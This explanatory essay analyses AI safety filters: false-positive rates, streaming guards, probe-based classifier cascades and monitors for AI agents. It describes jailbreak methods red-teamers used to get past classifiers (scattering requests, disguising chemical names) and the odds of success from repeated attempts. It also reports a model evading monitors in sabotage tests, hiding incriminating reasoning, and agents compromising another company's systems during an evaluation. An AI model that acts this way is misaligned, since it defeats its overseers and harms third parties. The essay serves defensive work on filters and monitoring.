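A typical user would hardly notice the same filter. ChatGPT's users sent about 26 messages a week each in July 2025, and at that pace a person would run into a false positive roughly once every 18 months. But false positives are not spread evenly, because a filter for biological weapons makes most of its mistakes on questions about biology. If all 500,000 came from the one exchange in a thousand that touches on some sensitive part of microbiology, the filter would be blocking half of those exchanges. That is an extreme case, but it shows how a filter with a low average false positive rate can still make an AI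 system useless to a virologist. Anthropic saw a milder version of this when it tested a classifier that uses the main model's activations and needs very little compute. At the same overall refusal rate on WildChat, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the company's text classifiers did.

### Repeated attempts

The illustration treats each harmful exchange as a separate event, but an attacker whose request fails can try again. In Anthropic's 2025 test, 4.4% of artificial jailbreak prompts succeeded against the classifiers. If every try had an independent 4.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries would be

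$$1 - (1 - 0.044)^{50} \approx 0.89.$$

The attacker would have better than even odds after 16 tries.

The 89% figure assumes that tries are independent, but real ones are not. The 4.4% is an average over many different prompts, and a few of them may nearly always work while the rest nearly always fail. Someone who sends a failing prompt 50 times would then keep failing, so 89% could be too high for a careless attacker. It could be too low for a patient one, who adapts and so can improve the chances from one try to the next.

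Anthropic's later red-teaming gives some idea of what persistent attackers can achieve. Participants looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the company counted a strategy as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on more than five. Against the latest system, they made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours and found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, or about 3,400 attempts at their average pace. Against an older system, with separate filters for requests and answers, they had found 13 in 695,000 attempts.

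The newer system looks almost four times as robust, but a single discovery is weak evidence. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A company can make this kind of search much harder by limiting repeated attempts. Under the simple formula, an attacker has a 20% chance of success with five tries, compared with 89% with 50. The limit has to apply to each person rather than each account, because someone with ten accounts would have 50 tries again. Limits matter more when attackers can automate their attempts. Anthropic reports that experts working outside its reward programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of its system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

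Repeated flags can also help to identify the attacker. Each flag multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by $r/f$, which is 0.95/0.0005, or 1,900. If one user in a million is an attacker, a single flag leaves the odds at about 1 to 526, and a second, independent flag would raise them to nearly 4 to 1. But if the filter flags half of the virologist's harmless requests, the second flag multiplies the odds by only 1.9, so a rule that closes accounts after two flags would close those of many scientists.

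### Errors differ between languages

Language can affect a filter's error rates as much as subject matter does. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares guard models on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that native speakers translated and adapted. WildGuard, an openly available guard model, had an F1 score of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic in strict mode, but 74.8 and 43.5 in loose mode. An operator who chose between the modes using only English tests would not see that the gap between the two languages grows from less than 4 points to more than 31.

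One likely reason is that a filter applies the same threshold to every language, although its scores may run higher in some than in others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) examines this with implicit hate, which attacks a group without relying on openly abusive words. With a simple list of banned words, languages with more missed hate tended to have fewer false positives (a rank correlation of −0.91). The list caught implicit hate mostly through words such as "gay" and "black", which also made it flag harmless text. A trained classifier with a fixed threshold showed a similar trade-off because its scores were calibrated differently across languages. The smallest guard model showed no clear trade-off.

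The same study compared guard models with native speakers on all its implicit-hate cases and at least 418 harmless cases per language, or every harmless case in English and Arabic. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hate caught and the share of harmless text passed, on which guessing scores 0.5. Depending on the language, the best guard model scored from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87, while individual native speakers scored from 0.70 to 0.99.

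Other tests find smaller effects. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) studies guards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. The average catch rate of five small general-purpose guards fell by only about one percentage point in languages other than English, whether or not those languages have much training text. Two larger models showed no change. But averages can hide individual changes that cancel out. One small guard changed its verdict on 10.8% of cases in Swahili and 11.1% in Amharic, though some of those verdicts might have changed with any rewording.

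The five guards' false-positive rate rose by 0.9 points in the languages with the least training text. That increase is small compared with the Arabic results, but it is 18 times the entire false-positive rate in the billion-exchange illustration. A chat filter with the same increase would wrongly refuse a Swahili speaker about once a month instead of once every 18 months.

An operator could set a separate threshold for each language. This would better balance false alarms against missed harmful text, but it would not help the classifier tell harmful text from harmless text. It also requires enough ordinary traffic in each language to set the threshold. At a refusal rate of 0.1%, it takes 100,000 Amharic conversations to produce 100 flags.

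The evidence also relies heavily on tests translated from English. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, tests guards on 72,229 items in six widely spoken languages. Some of these items come from PolyGuardPrompts, a translation of an English test set that *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also uses. Translated threats can test whether a filter understands a language, but not whether it recognises threats that only local people would make. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) tests guards on material grounded in African cultures, and most models missed more harm in the localised versions than in English. PolyGuard and CultureGuard, two guards built for many languages, instead missed the most harm in English. Guards that better cover neglected languages may therefore miss more harm in other languages.

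### Measuring false positives

Most of the scores above come from test sets with a far higher share of harmful content than any real service receives. One of the Qwen team's sets, for example, has 4,038 answers on politically sensitive topics, exactly half of them harmful. This is sensible for a test, because a random sample of that size from the imagined service would probably contain no harmful exchanges. But it makes precision look much better than it would be in use.

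Two hypothetical filters each catch 95% of harmful items, but the first flags 5% of harmless items and the second flags 0.05%. On a test set that is half harmful, their scores look similar, with precision of 95% and 99.9% and F1 scores of 95.0 and 97.4. On a billion exchanges a day, the first would produce about 50 million false positives and the second about 500,000. If about one exchange in a million is harmful, about one in 50,000 of the first filter's flags would be correct.

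A set with only 2,019 harmless items is also too small to measure a very low false-positive rate. A filter with a true rate of 0.05% would make about one mistake on them. A filter that made none could still plausibly have a true rate as high as 0.15%, or 1.5 million false positives a day.

The line between safe and unsafe also differs between test collections, as the results for Qwen3Guard's two modes showed. A flag that counts as correct on one test can therefore be a false positive on another. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the labels differ more for requests than for answers. The Qwen team suspects that some labellers mark a risky question as harmful, while others let it pass because they assume the model will answer safely.

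Live traffic gives a better estimate. In December 2025 Anthropic ran its latest filter in a "shadow deployment", in which the filter scored real conversations without affecting them. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from that month, and the company's figure for its early 2025 system was 0.38%. On the imagined service, the difference would be 3.3 million refusals a day. But a shadow deployment cannot measure the catch rate, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges passed without a flag. Developers still estimate that rate using attacks they have commissioned or written themselves.

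## Checking an answer while it is being written

A filter's catch rate usually includes every harmful answer it flags, even if a user of a live service would already have read the answer. Chatbots normally stream their answers, showing words on the screen while the model is still producing the rest, so a late flag cannot take back what has already appeared. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risks of streaming moderation, which means checking an answer piece by piece as the model writes it.

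The company could instead hold back the whole answer until the filter has checked it. But a model that writes 50 tokens a second takes 20 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer, and the user would see nothing during that time.

### Three ways to time the checks

Yu and colleagues compare three schedules for a guard model that reads answers:

- Check at the end. The guard runs once, after the model has finished writing.
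- Pause after each chunk. The model stops after each short piece of text and waits for a verdict.
- Check in parallel. The model writes the next chunk into a hidden buffer while the guard checks the text so far, and the user sees a chunk only after it has passed.

SentGuard, their own guard model, uses the parallel schedule. Its chunks end at any comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so many are only parts of sentences. Some cuts fall in awkward places, such as the middle of a decimal number. But the guard rereads the answer from the beginning each time, so a bad cut should delay a flag rather than prevent it.

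Suppose an answer has $N$ tokens in $M$ equal chunks, the model writes $v$ tokens a second, and each check takes $D$ seconds. The time until the user has the complete answer is then

$$T_{\text{end}} = \frac{N}{v} + D, \qquad T_{\text{pause}} = \frac{N}{v} + MD,$$

$$T_{\text{parallel}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\Delta + D, \qquad \Delta = \max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right).$$

$\Delta$ is the time a check still needs after the model has finished the next chunk. It is zero if the guard is faster than the model. The last check always adds its full $D$, because the model has nothing left to write.

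The average answer in the SentGuard tests had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds on average. A model writing 50 tokens a second needs 0.2 seconds for each chunk and 3.2 seconds for the whole answer. A single check at the end brings the total to 3.24 seconds. Pausing to check each of the 16 chunks adds 0.576 seconds, for a total of 3.78 seconds. If the model keeps writing during the checks, every check except the last finishes well before the next chunk does, so the total is again 3.24 seconds.

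At 500 tokens a second, the model finishes a chunk in 0.02 seconds, and each check takes 0.016 seconds longer than that. The parallel total is

$$0.32 + 15 \times 0.016 + 0.036 \approx 0.60 \text{ seconds}.$$

The totals don't include how long the user waits for the first words. If the company shows only checked text, that wait can be calculated from the same numbers.

| Schedule | First words at 50 tokens/s | Full answer at 50 tokens/s | First words at 500 tokens/s | Full answer at 500 tokens/s |
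|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.36 s | 0.36 s |
| Pause after each chunk | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | 0.06 s | 0.90 s |
| Check in parallel | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | 0.06 s | 0.60 s |

At 50 tokens a second, parallel checking gives the user the first words as early as pausing does and the last words as early as a single check at the end. It loses part of this advantage above about 278 tokens a second, when the model writes a ten-token chunk in less than the 36 milliseconds each check takes. The guard's 16 checks take 0.576 seconds in total, so the answer cannot arrive sooner than that, however fast the model is. Chunks of 20 tokens would double the limit to about 556 tokens a second if each check still took 36 milliseconds, but the user would then receive the text in larger, less frequent pieces.

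These figures are probably optimistic for a busy service. Yu and colleagues calculated them by replaying finished answers, using formulas that assume the guard is always free when a chunk arrives and every check takes equally long. But a guard that rereads the whole answer so far at each check has more to read near the end of a long answer. If a check took 108 milliseconds, three times the average, the guard would fall behind once the model wrote faster than about 93 tokens a second.

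Stopping a harmful answer early also saves the computing power needed to finish it. SentGuard reached a decision after 5% to 27% of a harmful answer's tokens, depending on the test collection.

### Judging an unfinished answer

A guard that checks answers in progress has to judge text without knowing how it ends. Most training datasets don't prepare it for this, because their labels cover whole exchanges. Suppose an answer begins "Mustard gas has a long history" and goes on to give a recipe. The complete answer is harmful, but if the developer copies that label to every partial version, the guard learns that a remark about history is harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, point out that even openings such as "I" or "The" would be labeled unsafe whenever they came from a harmful answer.

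Training only on complete answers avoids those false labels, but the guard must then judge partial answers, which were not in its training data. Yu and colleagues measured the effect using StreamSafe, their own collection of answers that include the model's reasoning as well as its final text. WildGuard had an F1 score of 95.4 on the finished answers. When it judged the same kind of answer chunk by chunk, it flagged 45% of the harmless ones at some point.

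Some of those extra flags come from checking more often, since each check is another chance for a mistake. If a guard wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless text at each of 16 independent checks, it would flag about 0.8% of harmless answers. The real increase should be smaller, because successive checks cover mostly the same text and tend to give the same result.

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of the Qwen team's guard model, scores every token as it arrives. Its developers trained it to find the earliest point at which an answer becomes unsafe. It counts an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe verdicts in a row, so a single odd score is not enough. On StreamSafe, it wrongly flagged 12.6% of harmless answers, compared with 45.4% for the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard applied chunk by chunk. But it was slower to detect harm, catching 37% of harmful answers within two chunks, compared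 with 52% for the full-answer version.

A fairer way to measure how much streaming lowers performance is to test each version on the job it was built for. Kavumba and colleagues collected the published results on six sets of answers. In strict mode, the largest full-answer version had an average F1 score of 83.6 and the largest streaming version 80.4, a loss of 3.2 points. The loss was under one point on one set, BeaverTails, and almost six points on another, SafeRLHF.

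Training a guard on labelled partial answers helps it react sooner. To train SentGuard, Yu and colleagues marked the first harmful sentence in each harmful answer. They labelled partial answers as safe if they stopped before that sentence and unsafe if they included it. On the WildGuardTest collection, SentGuard caught 89% of harmful answers within two chunks, compared with 61% for a version trained only on complete answers.

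SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two chunks and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones, averaged over five test collections. That false-positive rate is about 150 times the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on its own traffic, though the two are not directly comparable because test collections contain far more borderline material than ordinary conversations. Even so, a company would need strong evidence of a much lower rate on real traffic before letting such a guard block answers by itself.

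### Forecasting where an answer is going

The opening "To make the gas, you will need" contains no usable instruction. A guard trained to find the point where harm begins should let it pass, but a person would guess what comes next. Kavumba and colleagues trained a guard called StreamGuard to make that guess. For a request $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of an answer, $y_{\leq t}$, it estimates the expected harmfulness of the completed answer:

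$$V(x, y_{\leq t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,h(x,\; y_{\leq t} + \text{continuation})\,\right],$$

where $h$ is a score from 0 to 1 and the average runs over plausible continuations.

The researchers could not list every continuation of a partial answer, so they had four language models each complete it four times. An existing guard model then scored the 16 completed answers, and the average became the training target. If 12 continuations scored 1 and 4 scored 0, the target was 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low target if most of its continuations are harmless, even when the original answer turned out to be harmful. The method does not require anyone to mark the exact word at which the harm starts.

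The largest StreamGuard scored 81.9 on the six sets of answers, recovering a little under half of what Qwen3Guard-Stream lost. Kavumba and colleagues also tested timing on 813 harmful answers in which labellers had marked the first harmful sentence.

| Guard | Flagged by the end of that sentence | Flagged later | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

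The improvement came without more false positives on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, where StreamGuard's rate was 4.5% and Qwen3Guard-Stream's was 4.6%. But the two guards have different base models and training data, so forecasting may not explain the whole difference. In 91% of the 813 cases, the answer's first sentence was already harmful, so the test gives little information about answers that start innocently and turn harmful later, where forecasting should matter most. A flag at the end of the first harmful sentence is also too late to keep the user from seeing that sentence, unless a buffer is holding it back.

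A guard that forecasts the rest of an answer may stop it for something the model would never have written. The forecast relies on continuations from other models, but a guarded model with good refusal training might follow an alarming opening with a warning. Conversely, if the models supplying the continuations refuse very often, dangerous openings will look safe.

### Guards that reason before they decide

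Some developers have tried to improve guard models by having them write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This is slow because the guard generates the reasoning token by token. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed one such guard, which can read images as well as text. It wrote about 238 tokens per verdict and took 10.12 seconds on a single graphics card. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing anything and took 67.6 milliseconds, which is about 150 times faster.

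Under the SentGuard formulas, if a reasoning guard took 10.12 seconds per check and ran once at the end, a user would wait about 13 seconds for an answer that took 3.2 seconds to write. Checking all 16 chunks would take about 162 seconds, even if the guard ran while the model was writing. A large company with better hardware could speed this up considerably, but its checks would have to be 50 times faster to keep up with a model writing 50 tokens a second. ResponseGuard could already keep up with about 148 tokens a second.

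The reasoning guard took longer but did no better at judging answers, with an average F1 score of 76.6 against 77.3 for ResponseGuard. It did better on requests, scoring 78.7 against 75.9, mostly because of two sets of test cases with images. The delay from reasoning is less of a problem for requests, since a service checks each one only once, before the answer begins.

Na also had the reasoning guard rewrite its reasoning from scratch for the same cases. The verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases, which suggests that it was usually determined before the guard started to reason. This result covers only one guard on one family of tests. The two guards also have different base models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

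It was also hard to set a useful threshold for the reasoning guard, because it scored almost every case near 0 or near 1. When Na allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless cases, its catch rate fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

ResponseGuard is fast but not accurate enough to block answers by itself. In a streaming test, it stopped 95% of harmful answers before they were complete, typically 7% of the way in, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Na suggests using a fast guard on everything and passing uncertain cases to a slower guard or a person.

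### Pausing the stream for a second opinion

OpenAI uses an arrangement of this kind, pairing a fast topic classifier with a slower reasoning model that its GPT-5.6 system card calls a "safety reasoner". The reasoner assigns the answer to a category in a written list of threats and blocks it if that category is high-risk. It also determines whether to block an answer that the activation classifiers have paused. Those classifiers cover only higher-risk uses of the stronger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and are not used on the smaller Luna model. OpenAI kept the arrangement for GPT-6 Astra.

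This makes a slow guard practical because most answers never reach it. If the guard took 10 seconds and one answer in 1,000 triggered it, the average delay would be only 10 milliseconds per answer. The users who did wait would wait the full 10 seconds, however, and many of them would be biologists or security engineers. Still, a false positive at the first stage delays their answer instead of blocking it, so the company can set that stage's threshold lower than it could for a filter that blocks immediately.

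A pause cannot remove text that is already on the screen, so the activation classifiers have to react early. OpenAI says they detect when the model "may be about to generate harmful content". Like StreamGuard, they make a forecast, but they use the model that is writing the answer, so the forecast doesn't depend on what another model might have written next.

Reading activations also avoids the need for a second model to process the whole conversation. *PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes a small added component that reads activations from several of the main model's layers and produces a risk score for the text so far while the model computes its next token. Versions that keep a running summary of the answer were better at detecting harm that builds up over several sentences than a version that scores each token separately. The component added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the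 running time of a model with 122 billion parameters. On the 3.2-second answer, that would be roughly 26 to 72 milliseconds, about as much as one or two of SentGuard's checks.

The Alibaba team trained PGuard on labelled segments of text, which is less work than labelling every token and more precise than labelling whole answers. Classifiers of this kind, including Anthropic's, can be used only by someone with access to the main model's activations. A business that uses a closed model through a cloud service can therefore run SentGuard on the model's output but can't use PGuard.

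Besides the GPT-5.6 catch rates from its deliberately hard test set, OpenAI reports an early result of 93.5% on prompts from red-teamers who attempted six new tasks related to novel biological threats. All these figures measure how often the system raised a flag, but not how much of a harmful answer a user would have seen before the flag, which matters most for a system that streams its answers.

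OpenAI reports that SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. The test counts refusals by the model together with blocks by the filters, so the improvement may come more from Astra's training than from its monitors.

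### When the system acts instead of writing

An AI agent runs commands, edits files and sends messages, so it can do immediate damage, such as deleting a database, while harmful text does nothing until somebody uses it. The system can hold a command back until it passes a check, much as SentGuard holds back a chunk of text, and a short delay often doesn't matter because nobody is watching closely. But an agent may take hundreds of steps in one task, and the delays add up. A 10-second reasoning check before each of 300 steps would add 50 minutes, while a check as fast as ResponseGuard's would add about 20 seconds. Na notes that an agent controlling a robot often has to act within a single control step, which leaves no time to write out any reasoning.

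An agent can also react to being stopped by looking for another way to finish its task, whereas a blocked answer simply ends. OpenAI tested this with "auto-review", a check that can reject an agent's command. Each test began just after a rejection, and Astra never tried to get around the check. The result is encouraging, but the tests covered only one kind of safeguard in simulated office work.

In addition to its misuse filters, which look for users who want something harmful, OpenAI added a monitor for Astra that checks whether an agent goes beyond what its user asked for, such as by transferring sensitive data without permission. The monitor reads the agent's written reasoning and actions as well as the conversation, because the request itself may be entirely innocent.

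This monitor runs alongside the agent without holding up each action. If it detects something serious, it can pause or end the task, but OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can happen before it does. The number depends on how often the agent acts and how long the monitor takes. If an agent acted every two seconds and the monitor needed ten seconds to reach a verdict, the agent would take about five more actions before the monitor could stop it. In one incident, OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented this, but those safeguards were not in force during the evaluation.

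When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue. The user usually knows best whether the agent had permission, and is more likely to be the victim than the culprit. Such a review would make little sense for a weapons filter, where the user is the suspect. Tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface, which businesses use to build their own products, stop without this review.

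The monitor's coverage also depends on how the agent runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as covering all of Astra's tool use outside the company, at "significant compute cost". The system card lists one exception, an older programming interface in which the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. When requests arrive without an identifier linking each one to the previous one, the monitor can still examine them and send an alert, but it cannot reconstruct the whole task or pause it.

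Seeing the whole task also matters for catching misuse. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack with its models to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, which gives the filters many chances to interrupt it. But a user can spread the harmless-looking parts of an attack over several sessions or accounts, so OpenAI now has its monitors read more of the context for users it considers high-risk.

Monitoring an agent works best if its written reasoning is honest. The UK AI Security Institute found that monitors were much less reliable when they saw only GPT-5.6 Sol's actions than when they also read its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details. When researchers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. Most of this evidence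 comes from tests that instructed the model to hide what it was doing, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But if the trend continues in later models, monitors that read their reasoning will catch less, and companies will have to delay more actions until they pass a check.

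## Screening all traffic at low cost

Every check uses computing power, even when no user or agent has to wait for it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's early 2025 filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Nearly all of that went to screening harmless conversations.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a second-generation system, Constitutional Classifiers++, which uses 3.5% as much computing power as its predecessor. Anthropic built it in steps and paid red-teamers to attack each version, so there is some evidence of what each change contributed.

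### Judging a request and its answer together

The older system had one classifier for requests and another for answers, and the answer classifier had no access to the request. Some red-teamers exploited this by scattering a harmful request through a longer, harmless text for the model to piece together. Others exploited it by getting the model to disguise its answer, for example by giving chemicals harmless-sounding names.

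An answer about mixing two "food flavourings" looks like cooking unless it is read with the request that explains what the flavourings stand for. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate request and answer classifiers with a single exchange classifier that reads both texts. It scores the request before the model starts writing, then scores the growing answer alongside the request in batches of tokens. The system stores its earlier computations so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each batch. Requests split into scattered pieces also become easier to detect, because the model often reassembles the pieces in its answer.

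Anthropic ran its usual request classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on whole exchanges without training it specially for the task. The old answer classifier was a smaller model, so the filters now needed 50% more compute.

Red-teamers made 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier and found two high-risk vulnerabilities, about half the older system's rate. Of the 13 found in the older system, four worked on all eight test questions, and the rest worked on six or seven. Those four took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one strategy worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. These results are in the expected direction, but two vulnerabilities are too few to rule out chance. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time.

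Disguises that get an answer past the filter may also make that answer worse. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. When Anthropic applied two of the red-teamers' strategies to the same questions, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Anthropic finds this only somewhat reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

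### A cheap filter in front of a costly one

Most exchanges are so plainly harmless that a weaker classifier can clear them. In a cascade, a cheap filter reads everything and escalates only suspicious exchanges to a costlier one. If the cheap filter costs $c_1$ per exchange, the costly one $c_2$, and the cheap filter escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost per exchange is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

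Anthropic's cheap filter cost about a third as much as the costly one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so

$$\frac{c}{c_2} = \frac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43.$$

The cascade costs 43% as much as running the better classifier on all traffic, and the cheap filter accounts for 77% of that cost (0.333 of 0.433). Halving the cheap filter's cost would save 17 percentage points, compared with 5 for halving the share of traffic escalated to the better classifier.

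The filter that screens all traffic escalates what it flags instead of refusing it, so its threshold can be low. Anthropic set the threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal red-teaming data and accepted that the filter would also flag a tenth of ordinary traffic.

The whole system used 5.4 times less computing power than the exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from using a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second filter and from more efficient software, which together would have cut computing power by a factor of three even without a lighter filter in front. The cascade accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula gives, perhaps because of rounding or overheads that the formula leaves out.

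Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. The cascade therefore used much less compute with no visible loss of robustness, and the obvious way to reduce compute further was to find a first stage that needed less of it.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each of the main model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

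$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}.$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ holds the weights and $b$ is a constant. The sum $z_t$, called a logit, can be any number, and the second formula converts it to a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

The main model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each. In Anthropic's example, a model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, which makes

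$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A linear probe is so simple that it is hard to make accurate enough. In 2025, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Its newer probe uses activations from every layer, and Anthropic also changed how it trains the probe in two ways.

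One change is smoothing. During training, the probe's score at each token is the average logit over the latest 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

If one token has a logit of 12 and the 15 before it have logits of −4, the average is −3, and the text still counts as harmless. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

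The other change deals with harmless openings that carry the label "harmful" because of what follows them, a problem that text guards share. Anthropic gives each position in the text a weight that depends on the probe's own score there:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

$\ell_t$ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at position $t$, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. Anthropic used $\tau = 1$.

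If the smoothed logits at three positions are −4, 0 and 4, their weights are about 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.982. When the exchange is harmful, the loss barely penalizes the probe for correctly rating the opening harmless. When the exchange is harmless, the penalty is severe, because the confident false alarm at the third position gets 98% of the weight. This heavy penalty suits streaming, where a single flag can stop an answer.

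Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had not used for training. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe, which was better than the low-compute filter in the two-stage cascade and almost as good as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research papers, dropping either of the two training changes roughly tripled the number of successful attacks.

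The probe's scores also correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. A weighted average of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either alone, and more than an average of the two text classifiers. Defence in depth depends on such differences between filters, and OpenAI's separate checks on prompts and answers seemed to differ much less. Anthropic chose the weights using the same attacks on which it reported the results, which slightly overstates the combination's performance, but equal weights did almost as well.

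### The finished system

In the final design, the probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to Haiku. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives a total cost of about $0.055\,c_2$, compared with $0.43\,c_2$ for the earlier cascade. This eightfold reduction matches the figure Anthropic reports. The company estimates that the filters would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

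| System | Computing cost of filters (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

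The fall in cost is the best supported of these results because it doesn't depend on counting rare events and it agrees with a simple calculation. The improvements in refusals and robustness are harder to establish.

### Fewer refusals, but by how much?

Anthropic announced that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, a drop of 87%. The 0.38% comes from the original 2025 study. When the company rebuilt that design for the new comparison, with a threshold chosen on WildChat, the rebuilt version refused 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from 0.073% is 32%. On a service with a billion exchanges a day, that would mean 230,000 fewer refusals a day, compared with 3.3 million fewer if the starting rate were 0.38%.

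The final system also had a higher refusal rate than either of the intermediate ones. The rates are not quite comparable, because those for the earlier systems come from their first week in live use and the final system's comes from a month of shadow deployment. People blocked by a live filter may rephrase their question and trigger it again, which cannot happen in shadow deployment because the filter blocks nothing. The final system's 0.05% rate is low, and it uses a small fraction of the compute previously needed, but most of the advertised fall in refusals happened before Anthropic added probes or a cascade.

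### One vulnerability against thirteen

The final system's low vulnerability rate is based on a single discovered vulnerability. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate per thousand attempts is about 0.0001 to 0.028 for the final system and 0.010 to 0.032 for the older one. The final system's interval covers most of the older system's, so chance could explain the difference.

The campaigns also differed in ways that could bias the comparison in either direction. For the later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the true improvement could be larger than measured. But the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older one Claude Sonnet 3.7, and a newer model may refuse more by itself. Anthropic also counted only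 the attempts of participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifier. This excludes people who were using the free access for something else, but it makes the number of attempts depend partly on the filter being tested.

Anthropic notes that the one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery against any earlier system. That comparison favours whichever system has the fewest discoveries, because the quickest of 13 will usually take less time than a single one, even if all 14 are equally hard. Discoveries against the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average.

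No participant found a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. But no participant found one for the two-stage cascade either, and experts outside the reward programme broke it. The red-teaming therefore shows what one group of paid participants could do, and a more determined group might do better. Anthropic does not report a similar expert attack on the final system.

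The company also learned during testing that ordinary software bugs can work as jailbreaks. For instance, if the system fails to send part of a conversation to the classifier, even a good classifier may miss harmful content there. A cascade has more connections that can break than a single filter, which is a reason to test the complete service and not only its models.

### What the cheap filter misses

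With independent layers of defence, an attack has to get past all of them, because any one can stop it. A cascade like Anthropic's works the other way round. It blocks an exchange only if the cheap filter escalates it and the second stage then confirms the suspicion, so an attacker needs to beat only one of the two. The overall catch rate is

$$r = r_1 \times r_{2\mid 1},$$

where $r_1$ is the share of harmful exchanges that the cheap filter escalates and $r_{2\mid 1}$ is the share of those that the second stage blocks. If the rates are 98% and 95%, the cascade catches 93.1%. Replacing the second stage with a perfect classifier would raise this to 98% and no further.

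There are also fewer false positives, for the same reason. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, but the complete system refused only 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalations.

The company can raise the 98% by lowering the probe's threshold, but the probe then escalates more traffic to the second stage. When the probe escalates 5.5% of traffic, escalating one more percentage point raises the total cost by about 18%.

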